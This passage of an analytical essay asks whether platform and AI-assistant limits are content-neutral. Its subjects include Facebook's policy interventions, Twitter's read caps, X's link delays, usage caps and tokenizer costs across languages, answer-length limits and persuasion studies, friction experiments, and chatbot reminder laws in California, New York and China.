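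The memo's author considered some innocent explanations for involving policy staff in the decision, such as their knowledge of local languages and politics and their ability to warn of legal risks. The author replied that an independent team could supply that knowledge without having power over the decision, and proposed a firewall like the one newspapers try to keep between their editors and their business side. A colleague commented that Twitter already had separate reporting lines for the two kinds of policy work. The author believed that Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews decisions about individual posts, had no authority over ranking changes, so it would not have helped much.

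One commenter at Facebook thought the author was contradictory in wanting less interference from executives but more interference with users' speech. The author answered that a company could hold firm opinions about content without favouring a political party, as *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* do. Another colleague feared that following the advice could hasten Facebook's demise.

The memo gives one employee's view, and some of the decisions it describes may have had other causes. In one case, about an Indian politician accused of hate speech, Facebook publicly conceded that an official had raised political concerns but denied that they were the only factor, which still admits that they were one factor.

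The memo also describes exemptions. In early 2020, the policy team challenged several penalties Facebook had imposed on publishers for repeatedly posting misinformation, and one challenge described the publisher as "extremely sensitive". In the United States, the team appeared to intervene almost exclusively on behalf of conservative publishers. Those penalties depended on content, but a company could just as easily excuse a sensitive publisher from a depth cap.

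### Paying for a higher limit

Twitter openly gave a higher limit to anyone who paid. On 1 July 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, announced temporary limits on how many posts people could read in a day. Verified accounts could read 6,000, unverified ones 600 and new unverified ones 300. Later that day he raised the limits to 10,000, 1,000 and 500. By then most people got verified by subscribing for about $8 a month.

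Musk said he imposed the limits because outsiders were using software to copy huge numbers of posts, which strained the service. That purpose favours no message over another, and Twitter could apply the limits without reading any posts. But a subscriber could read ten times as many posts as someone with an established unpaid account. Under Patten's standard of equal treatment, this would count against the rule, though most businesses give paying customers something extra.

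The exemption only partly fitted Musk's stated purpose. Copying a million posts a day required 1,000 established free accounts or 100 paid ones, which would have cost about $800 a month in total. A company that sold the data could easily afford that, but a volunteer who monitored posts about floods or wildfires might not have been able to. Payment does leave a trail that makes it easier to find and block the owner of 100 accounts, but Twitter could have gained that advantage by checking identities without charging, or by giving free access to emergency monitors and researchers.

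If Twitter had given researchers free access, it would have had to decide who counted as a researcher, and it might have favoured those who wrote kindly about the company. Charging friendly and hostile researchers the same price avoids that problem, but it discriminates by wealth. AI companies also use payment to decide who may send their assistants more messages.

arXiv took the opposite course and made no exception for deadlines. People with a conference approaching have to plan their submissions in advance, according to 闻乐's summary of its guidance. This spares arXiv from ruling on which deadlines are important. It also means that fields organised around a few large conferences, such as computer science, feel a monthly limit more than fields whose journals accept papers all year.

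### Five seconds for chosen websites

In August 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that X, formerly Twitter, was delaying links to certain websites by about five seconds. The sites included *The New York Times*, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Bluesky and Substack. Links to most other sites opened almost at once. Several of the delayed sites competed with X, and its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly attacked some of the others. The delays began to disappear after the newspaper asked about them, and X gave no explanation.

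Hardly anyone would call the delay neutral, because X had chosen which websites to slow, even though the software needed only a website's address and not the text of the post or the article. In that respect, the delay was more like the Chinese government's slowing of Google's services than a forwarding limit that applies to everyone.

A five-second delay can turn away many readers. If a newspaper gets 100,000 visits a day from X and one reader in ten gives up during the wait, it loses 10,000 visits a day.

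Outsiders caught X delaying some links because a delay is easy to time. Anyone could click on links to fifty sites and compare how long they took. Outsiders would have found it much harder to catch X showing posts with those links to fewer people. Regular tests by independent researchers could therefore keep companies honest about delays, but they would be a weaker check on ranking.

### Which result counts as success

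A platform can adopt a limit without favouring anyone and still abandon it for reasons its users would reject. Facebook's violence-prevention team planned to track measures of both harm and growth. If those measures had conflicted, someone would have had to decide which mattered more.

The employee who wrote *Political Influences on Content Policy* set out the choice as a formula in another note. A team's goal might be

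*engagement* − *β* × *prevalence*,

where prevalence is the amount of bad content that people see and *β* is the weight that the company gives to reducing it. Suppose a reshare cap lowers engagement by 3 points and prevalence by 5. The cap is worth having only if *β* is above 0.6. An experiment can measure the 3 and the 5, but it can't show what *β* should be. Someone responsible for advertising revenue might choose 0.1, and a family that had fled a mob might choose 100.

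Zuckerberg reportedly set a stricter condition when staff proposed to stop rewarding likely reshares for every kind of post. According to an internal account that the press later published, he did not want to launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, Facebook's engagement score. Under that condition, a large enough loss of engagement would rule out the change however much misinformation it prevented.

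The same employee doubted that content-blind changes of this kind were a good way to reach the team's goals. The note gives a post's score in simplified form as

*V* = *γ*₁(*upstream* + *γ*₂ × *downstream*).

Here "upstream" is the engagement Facebook expects from the person who sees the post, and "downstream" is the engagement it expects from others if that person shares it. Facebook sets the weights *γ*₁ and *γ*₂. Suppose a harmless post and a false one each have 10 upstream and 20 downstream, and both weights are 1, so each post scores 30. If a classifier flags the false post and Facebook halves that post's *γ*₁, its score drops to 15 while the harmless post stays at 30. If Facebook instead sets *γ*₂ to zero for all posts, both score 10.

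This is a good argument where classifiers work, but a much weaker one in the At-Risk Countries where Facebook's classifiers had gaps.

The note also describes how a company can undo its own limit. Suppose Facebook gives reshares less weight, and clickbait spreads less as a result. If Facebook still judges other experiments by total engagement, an engineer who finds a new way to show people clickbait will get good results and permission to launch it. After a few such launches the clickbait may be back, even though the limit is still in force and nobody has decided to weaken it. To prevent this, Facebook would have to judge all its teams by the goal the limit is meant to serve.

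arXiv's cap also looks different under different measures. Times Higher Education judged it by total submissions, but arXiv mainly wanted to save moderators' time. Suppose the cap stops 1,000 poor papers that would have taken half an hour each to assess, while 3,000 more people submit one decent paper each, which takes five minutes. The total rises by 2,000, but the moderators' work falls from 500 hours to 250. arXiv could find out whether anything like this has happened by recording how long moderators spend on each paper and how long authors wait.

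Those records would still leave out the papers that authors never sent because they had used up their two places or feared rejection. Avasthi cares most about these papers, particularly the negative results and small findings that no journal wants to publish. arXiv could ask a sample of authors what they had held back, but someone would have to read that work to judge whether losing it mattered.

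## Usage caps and length limits on AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also have limits that apply regardless of what people say, but these work differently from WhatsApp's. WhatsApp's forwarding limit interrupts chains of people passing on the same message, whereas an assistant writes each answer anew for one person, so its limits have no forwarding to interrupt.

### Fewer answers, same slant

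A usage cap limits how much a person can ask of an assistant, measured in messages, time or tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes). If 1,000 people each ask five questions a day and the company lowers the daily cap from five to one, the number of answers falls from 5,000 to 1,000. Lowering a forwarding limit from five people to one reduces a message's spread by far more, because each recipient can forward it again and the reduction compounds with every round.

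The relay model, in which messages get less accurate as people pass them on, doesn't apply either, because an assistant's mistake is in its original answer and everyone who asks the same question may get it directly.

People can still pass an assistant's answer along a chain once someone pastes it into a group chat. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and users call on it in public political debates. Forwarding limits and reshare caps apply to that text as they do to any other, but the platform carrying the text imposes them, not the assistant.

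A cap on quantity also leaves slant unchanged. If 60 of an assistant's 100 answers about politics lean one way, a cap that halves the total would leave 30 of 50 leaning that way. People would read fewer slanted answers, but the proportion would still be 60%, so the cap's selectivity is 1.

A cap can change the slant of the answers people receive if it moves them to another model. Before May 2026, according to Google, Gemini users who had used up their allowance of the stronger models could continue with a faster one. Suppose the stronger model leans one way in 60% of its answers and the faster one leans the same way in 70%. Someone who gets 50 answers from each receives 65 slanted answers out of 100, even if the cap was set only because of computing costs.

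WhatsApp limits messages that its users wrote, whereas an AI company trains the model that writes the answers it limits. The company therefore influences what the answers say as well as how much users can get, so even a neutral cap is weak evidence that the service as a whole is neutral.

### What the companies count

Some of the earlier problems carry over, including unequal burdens and the choice of what to count. The companies' help pages describe the main caps in late 2026 roughly as follows. Work and Codex are the parts of ChatGPT that carry out longer tasks and write software.

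| Service | What uses up the allowance | When it refills | What paying more changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's everyday text chats, Free and Go plans | No fixed allowance | Does not apply | Stronger models on higher plans |
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | Depends on the model, task and settings | Every five hours and every week, on many plans | Pro plans have no five-hour limit |
| Claude, paid plans | Depends on length, complexity, features, model and effort | Every five hours and every week | Max allows five times as much as Pro |
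| Gemini | Depends on complexity, features and length of chat | Every five hours, up to a weekly limit | Between 2 and 80 times the standard limit |

Some caps still count messages. According to OpenAI, a Standard seat on ChatGPT Business includes 15 messages a month to the Pro models, while a Premium seat includes 50 a week. Google also used to state its caps in prompts, and AI Pro subscribers could send up to 100 a day to its most advanced model. It switched to measuring computing use in May 2026, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*.

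As with arXiv's monthly cap, the choice of unit determines who runs out first. Under a limit of 100 prompts a day, someone with 150 one-line grammar questions has to stop before finishing, while someone who uploads 90 long contracts doesn't. Under a limit on computing, the person with the contracts would probably run out first. The computing limit fits the company's costs better, but neither limit requires anyone to judge what users are asking about.

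The stated purpose of Claude's limits is also content-neutral. Anthropic says it may change them "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". This purpose is more clearly neutral than slowing misinformation, because it would apply even if every answer were true.

One possible exception is Gemini, where some users say that Google's internal safety checks have counted against their allowance, according to *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). If they are right, and questions about drugs or weapons set off more checks, a pharmacist or a crime novelist would run out sooner than someone asking about gardening. The cap would then depend indirectly on content, even though Google had set it only to save computing.

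Users can't easily check any of this. Anyone can test WhatsApp's ceiling by trying to forward a message to a sixth chat. By contrast, OpenAI estimates that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, depending on the task and settings. A subscriber cut off after six messages can't tell whether the tasks were large or the usage was miscounted. OpenAI's support staff can't investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit early.

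In November 2026 OpenAI said that it had made a mistake in metering usage when it launched GPT-6.2, and that the same work would now use more of a subscriber's allowance. Customers could reach their limits up to 40% faster, according to *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026). About a week later, McNeal reports, one Gemini subscriber calculated that the weekly allowance on Google's top plan had dropped from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. This is one user's measurement, and it would have been unnecessary if Google had published the limit in plain units.

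### What free users get instead

Twitter let paying users read ten times as many posts as non-paying users. Google's AI Pro plan has four times the standard Gemini limit, and its most expensive plan, the larger version of AI Ultra, has 20 times the AI Pro limit, or 80 times the limit of a free account.

One company, OpenAI, has closed the gap in quantity for ordinary text, though. ChatGPT's free users have had unlimited text chats since August 2026, apart from abuse safeguards and temporary restrictions at busy times, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. But Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free accounts can use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. In October, Google similarly restricted people without a subscription to its Flash-Lite model.

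A limit on quality, unlike a limit on quantity, affects every answer. Suppose the shopkeepers' organiser in the main-street dispute pays for a strong model and the parents' organiser uses a free one. Both can ask as many questions as they like about the council's traffic study, but the strong model may find a flaw that the free one misses. The parents' organiser has no way of knowing what the better answer would have been. A cap of ten good answers a day might serve the parents better, since they could save their questions for the study.

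The companies can reply that stronger models cost more to run and that someone has to pay. This is true, and an unlimited small model is very valuable to people who had nothing before. But counting messages can make access look equal even when the answers people receive differ greatly in quality.

### The same question in Khmer

Before a model can read text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, using a fixed list of word fragments built from a large collection of text. Fragments that were common in that collection get their own token, so a common English word is often one token, while a word in a language that was rare in the collection may be split into many, sometimes several for a single letter.

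*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The differences remained even in tokenizers designed for many languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia and colleagues, 2023) studied 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for OpenAI's models and got worse results. These speakers also tended to live in regions where the service was already harder to afford.

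Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations, using the tokenizers of models widely used in 2026. The table shows how many tokens each translation needs per English token.

| Tokenizer | French | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5 models) | 1.36 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
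| Google (Gemma 3) | 1.41 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Alibaba (Qwen3) | 1.56 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| Meta (Llama 3) | 1.58 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Mistral (Tekken) | 1.31 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

Serval has designed a rival tokenizer for French, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones handle French badly. But most of these tokenizers are public, and anyone can repeat the counts for those. The counts also vary between tokenizers in ways that suggest the differences between languages are partly a design choice. The tokenizer from Mistral, a French company, uses the fewest tokens for French and by far the most for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Google's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Hindi than for French, while Alibaba's uses almost three times as many.

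If a usage cap allows 100,000 tokens, and a short question and its answer use 500 tokens in English, an English speaker gets 200 such exchanges. With OpenAI's tokenizer, the same exchange in Khmer uses 500 × 3.24 = 1,620 tokens, so a Khmer speaker gets about 62. With Mistral's tokenizer, it uses 7,160 tokens, so a Khmer speaker gets about 14.

The gap is smaller if the allowance goes on a single long conversation. A model usually reads the whole conversation again before each new answer, so if each exchange adds *t* tokens, *n* exchanges use

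*t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens in all. With 100,000 tokens, the English speaker can complete 19 exchanges and the Khmer speaker 10. The number of exchanges falls roughly with the square root of the cost per exchange, so 3.24 times the cost means only about 1.8 times fewer exchanges. Companies can also store what the model has already read to save computing, which would change these numbers.

Conversations also have a length limit, because a model can process only a certain number of tokens at once (its context window). Serval calculates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds between 24% and 37% less content in French than in English. At OpenAI's rate for Khmer, it would hold 69% less, so the beginning of a long conversation would fall outside the window much sooner.

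It is uncertain how much this affects subscribers, because the companies don't publish the formulas behind their allowances. They do say that longer conversations use more, so the number of tokens presumably matters. In 2025, Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* described a relatively short conversation as "approximately 200 English sentences", a measure of little use to someone writing in Khmer. Free users of ChatGPT no longer have a cap on ordinary text chats, so their language can't make them reach one sooner. The inequality now mainly affects people who pay, people who use capped features, and businesses that buy tokens directly. A Cambodian company that built a tutoring service in Khmer on Mistral's tokenizer would have to buy about 14 times as many tokens as an English-language competitor for the same lessons.

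### Fixing the count

A token cap gives each customer the same amount of computing, and Khmer does use more of it, so a company could defend the cap as equal treatment. But Khmer uses more because of the tokenizer the company chose, so the unequal effect is at least partly the company's own doing, unlike a surge of interest in breaking news.

Better tokenizers need not leave English speakers much worse off. Serval trained small experimental tokenizers on text collections that differed only in their shares of French and English. With no French in the collection, French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. Raising the share of French to 25% cut that ratio to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. These experiments covered only two languages, whereas a company that serves a hundred has to divide the same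 list of fragments among all of them. For example, Serval's own French tokenizer uses about 30% more tokens than Mistral's on Spanish and 38% more on German.

A company can also keep its tokenizer and change what it counts. If it counts messages, a question in Khmer uses as much of the allowance as the same question in English. It could also adjust each customer's token count for the average in their language, so that 1,620 tokens of Khmer count as 500. The software would have to recognise the language but not the message's content. English speakers would then pay part of the cost of serving Khmer speakers, much as light users already subsidise heavy users who pay the same subscription price. Since the company accepts that subsidy, any objection it might have to this one would have to be about its size.

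### Would shorter answers persuade people less?

A company might cap the length of its assistant's answers to save computing power, to make them easier to read, or to make the assistant less persuasive, and the cap could have the same wording in each case. Research on chatbots makes the last reason plausible, and that is the reason that raises doubts about whether the cap is neutral.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position, and drew the topics from a politically balanced list of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared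 these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points. Instructing it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points. Techniques from psychology, such as moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

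The number of factual claims seems to be an important part of the explanation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

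If each claim adds 0.30 points to a conversation's effect, cutting the conversation from 25 claims to 10 would reduce the effect by 4.5 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, and strategies that produce more claims may also differ in other ways. In one experiment, extra training for persuasion added 1.15 claims and 2.32 points. At that rate, the added claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points, so the training must have changed something else as well.

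A comparison with short texts also suggests that length limits would have a modest effect. Some participants read a single 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message kept about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. A limit on each answer also wouldn't end the conversation, because an interested user can ask for more. It would mostly add friction, as WhatsApp's forwarding limit does for someone determined to forward a message.

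### Who decides what to leave out

The neutrality of a length limit on an AI assistant depends more on who chooses what to include than on the word count. If an answer has room for only three arguments, the company's model selects them, whereas a user who may forward a message to only five chats still chooses which five.

If a resident asks whether the town should close its main street to cars, a full answer might give three arguments for closing it (safety, cleaner air and quieter evenings) and three against (lost trade, longer detours and access for disabled drivers). If a length limit leaves room for only three, the assistant must give one side more arguments than the other. It might choose the arguments that came up most often in its training text, which would favour whichever side has written more, or those that affect the most people, which would leave out disabled drivers. A limit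 of four allows an even split, but the assistant still has to choose which two arguments to keep on each side.

Length limits may also favor one-sided answers over balanced ones. A 100-word answer can make a decent case for closing the street, but a balanced answer of the same length has only 50 words for each side and none for saying how strong the evidence is. A company that limits length to protect people from persuasion could make its answers easier to read but less fair.

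A length limit also does not favor true claims over false ones. If a long answer contains 20 true claims and 5 false ones, and the assistant drops claims at random until 10 remain, the reader gets about 8 true claims and 2 false ones, so the false share is still a fifth. That share would fall only if the assistant dropped its most doubtful claims first, which requires a judgement about content. The limit would also make an assistant worse at persuading people of true things, for example when a worried parent asks about a vaccine.

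Limiting the length of answers is a content-neutral way to save computing if the limit applies to recipes and software as well as politics. If the limit is meant to reduce persuasion, its purpose is not neutral even though the rule is. Under either purpose, the model's choice of which arguments to include depends on their content. An American law that required short answers to reduce persuasion would probably not be content-neutral under *McCullen*, because it would target harm that comes from how people react to speech.

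A company that wants a less persuasive assistant has better tools than usage caps and length limits, such as post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a finished model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that were about equal in size but had different post-training. One moved opinions by 11.76 points and the other by 8.62. The 3.14-point difference is larger than the 1.59 points they would expect from training a model with ten times as much computing. However, the researchers told their models to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't told to do, so these figures don't measure how much assistants influence people who just ask a question.

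### Rules against mass persuasion

A company can forbid the use it is worried about instead of shortening every answer. In January 2024 OpenAI said it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying, because it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Anthropic also had a broad ban on campaign material, but in September 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. It said the old rule had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

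These rules openly depend on content, because the company has to know what a text is for before it can refuse to write it. They can still treat opposing opinions equally. A ban on campaign leaflets applies to both the shopkeepers and the parents, whatever their views on closing the street. But it may affect them unevenly, since the shopkeepers might be able to pay a copywriter and the parents might not.

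The boundary is hard to draw because a request for "the best arguments against closing the street" could come from a campaigner or from a pupil preparing for a debate. Software making this decision may classify a leaflet about taxes as political but miss one about eating less meat. A company could check for this by sending its assistant 500 similarly worded requests for each side of various disputes and publishing how often the assistant refused each side. Outsiders could run the same test, as they did when Republicans accused Twitter of targeting them with its prompt to read articles before sharing them.

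A usage cap is a poor substitute for such a rule, because campaigns can buy as much use as they need. Companies sell access to their models by the token, separately from subscriptions, so a cap on subscriptions would mainly stop a volunteer writing letters to neighbours. Serval gives Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens for prompts of ordinary length. If a campaign held 100,000 conversations with voters, each using 10,000 input tokens, the input would cost $2,000. Replies would cost extra, but the total would still be small for a national campaign.

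A company's ban can apply to the national campaign only if the campaign uses the company's own service. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which was as large as the effect of an older version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, where no company can refuse requests or count messages.

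Bans on campaigning also govern what customers do, not how the assistant answers a voter who asks it directly about a candidate. If 60 of every 100 such answers lean one way, the company can comply with its own rule and still influence more people than any campaign it turned away. To address that, it would have to define a fair answer about politics and measure its model against that definition.

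## Pauses, reminders and slower answers in AI assistants

A company can change when people get an assistant's answers without changing the number or length of those answers. It can delay an answer for a few seconds, ask users to decide before they see the assistant's advice, or suggest a break after a long session. These measures resemble share prompts, because anyone willing to wait or click can continue. Twitter's prompt slowed liberals more than conservatives, and pauses in an assistant may also affect some people more than others.

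### Thirty seconds before the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether pauses could reduce overreliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. The 199 participants, all in the United States, looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but the researchers made it pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

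Some participants saw the advice at once. Others met one of three kinds of friction:

- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They made a decision, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
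| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Friction reduced overreliance on the AI by a quarter, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly, so making people wait for the AI's answer may work about as well as making them decide before they see it.

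The overall score barely changed, which suggests that friction also led people to reject good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of participants chose correctly with immediate advice and 67% with friction. Friction therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, friction improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, friction would result in almost four fewer correct answers in every hundred.

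This rough estimate suggests that a pause before every answer makes little sense for an accurate assistant, though one wrong answer about a drug dose can matter more than many about cooking. Buçinca and colleagues propose using friction only where software predicts it will help, for example because the AI is uncertain. That would probably work better, but the software would have to analyze the question, so the rule would no longer be content-blind.

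### Do people who enjoy thinking gain more?

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the half with higher scores, friction cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They warned that friction might widen the gap between the two groups, since the first group already did better at the task. That group also liked and trusted the versions with friction less.

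The evidence that one group benefited more than the other is weaker than it sounds. The two falls differ by 7 points, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 20 points on that difference. When the AI was wrong, friction also raised the rate at which people found the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The first group gained more on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, but chance could explain that too.

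A later nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina had a similar result. People learned more from explanations without a recommendation if they had a high need for cognition, according to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025).

Experiments with language models have not yet confirmed or refuted the pattern. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o, some with deliberate errors. Before judging a draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, while others had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group overrelied less than the what-if group, but neither differed significantly from a group that was asked no questions.

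In a further analysis that adjusted for individual differences, people with a higher need for cognition judged the drafts slightly more accurately. But this analysis contradicts the plain averages. It ranks the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first, and suggests that people did better, not worse, on drafts with errors. If the codes for right and wrong answers were accidentally swapped, the weak link with need for cognition would also reverse. Even if the link is correct, it doesn't show that the questions helped these people more than others.

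### Who has time to wait

How much time people have may matter more than their personality. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic problem and write a reasoned decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot for the first third, the last third, all or none of that time.

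People who started without the chatbot wrote better essays than those who had it from the start when given 30 minutes, but worse ones when given 10. A rule that made everyone start without the chatbot would therefore help a student with a free evening and hurt one who had to finish an essay between shifts, even if both enjoyed thinking equally.

A pause meant to make users think can instead raise their opinion of the answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for GPT-4o to start answering. The length of the wait did not change how people used the assistant, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although the researchers had added the delay. An unexplained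 pause could therefore make people trust a wrong answer more. A company that wants users to think during a pause should tell them what the pause is for.

Some kinds of friction also make physical demands. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six designs with 24 people. In one, users had to hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard to see the answer. Another showed the answer for only 15 seconds at a time. All six slowed users down and made them feel more strongly that the writing was their own, but the same design could help or obstruct people depending on their goals. Someone with the use of only one hand could hardly hold down the four keys, and a slow reader would have to unlock the timed answer more often than a fast one.

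### Waiting or making an effort

A company could unlock help when a user has made an effort, instead of after a fixed time. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an experiment with 398 people, most of whom wrote an essay about the four-day week with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One group could ask it to write text from the start. Two other groups began with a version that acted more like a tutor. Participants in the "effort" group got the text-writing version once their draft stated a position and gave an argument for it. Each participant in the "clock" group got it at the moment a matched member of the effort group had unlocked it, regardless of what the participant had written.

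Text copied from the AI made up 47% of the average essay in the group with immediate access, 27% in the group required to make an effort and 25% in the group that faced a delay. Requiring effort therefore reduced copying no more than a delay did.

The effort group had one advantage later, when everyone checked AI-written passages for errors without help. Its members took 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 in the clock group and 22.2 in the immediate-access group, and were about as accurate overall. However, the researchers recruited the clock group separately, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from getting the text-writing version on schedule, so differences between the effort and clock groups may have other causes.

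The clock didn't require people to write anything, and 16 of the 60 members of the clock group who gained access to the text-writing version still had an empty draft. But the clock also works without checking what people have written, whereas the effort rule relies on a classifier that reads the draft. The classifier favours neither side, since it accepts an argument for or against the four-day week, but it would presumably never unlock the tool for someone who wanted to set out both sides without choosing one.

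In the experiment, 9 of the 107 people in the effort group never met the requirement. Nearly all the participants had a degree, so people with less schooling might fail more often.

### Reminders required by law

Some governments now require companion chatbots to show reminders. California and New York both set a three-hour interval, but their rules apply to different people and require different messages.

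The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator that knows a user is a minor must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and that notice need not mention breaks. An earlier version would have required a reminder every three hours for all users, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

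In New York, operators of AI companions must notify users of any age that they aren't communicating with a human, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. It need not suggest a break, but the governor's office described the requirement as a way to "interrupt extended use", in an announcement reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

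In December 2025, China published a draft rule that required a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, according to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025). It also required providers to remind users that the content came from an AI when they first used the service, logged back in, or showed signs of excessive reliance or addiction. The final measures, which may differ from the draft in these details, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They apply to services that imitate human personality to provide continuous emotional interaction, China Daily reports.

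| Rule | Who gets the reminder | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | Three hours of continuing conversation |
| New York | All users | The start of a conversation, then every three hours |
| China (2025 draft) | All users | Two hours of continuous use, first use, a new login, or signs of addiction |

California's three-hour threshold for break reminders applies regardless of content, but it is a crude measure of dependence. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends more than 17 hours a week on it, yet the law never requires a reminder. It does require one for a teenager who spends four hours on the chatbot on a single Sunday. The law also leaves "continuing" undefined, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute break restarts the three-hour count.

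Other parts of these rules do depend on content. California exempts a chatbot in a video game only if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. The exemption depends on the topics a product can discuss, not on what a particular user says.

A company can check for signs of addiction by counting the hours people spend with an assistant, which doesn't require reading their messages, or by looking for sentences such as "you're the only one who understands me". According to SiliconANGLE (2025), China's draft rules required providers to build systems that assess users' emotions, which would be difficult without analysing what users say.

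California and New York require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Software can recognise those thoughts only by reading the conversation, so operators can't follow these rules without examining content.

### A neutral reminder for a lonely user

The purpose of the reminders is not fully neutral either. Bores, a New York lawmaker, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that the interruption was meant to keep people from becoming emotionally attached to an AI. That purpose doesn't favor any opinion, but it rests on a judgment that such attachment is unhealthy.

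It is also uncertain whether reminders work. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may not help people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and they fear that reminders could make isolated people more distressed. They add in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* that the harm probably depends on the subject, since the same reminder may hurt someone talking about loneliness but hardly bother someone in a less emotional conversation.

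This claim by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo rests on argument rather than a trial. If they are right, a reminder that ignores content will be hardest on the people it is supposed to protect. An operator could delay the reminder during a painful conversation, but would first have to detect that the conversation was painful.

### A slower model for sensitive conversations

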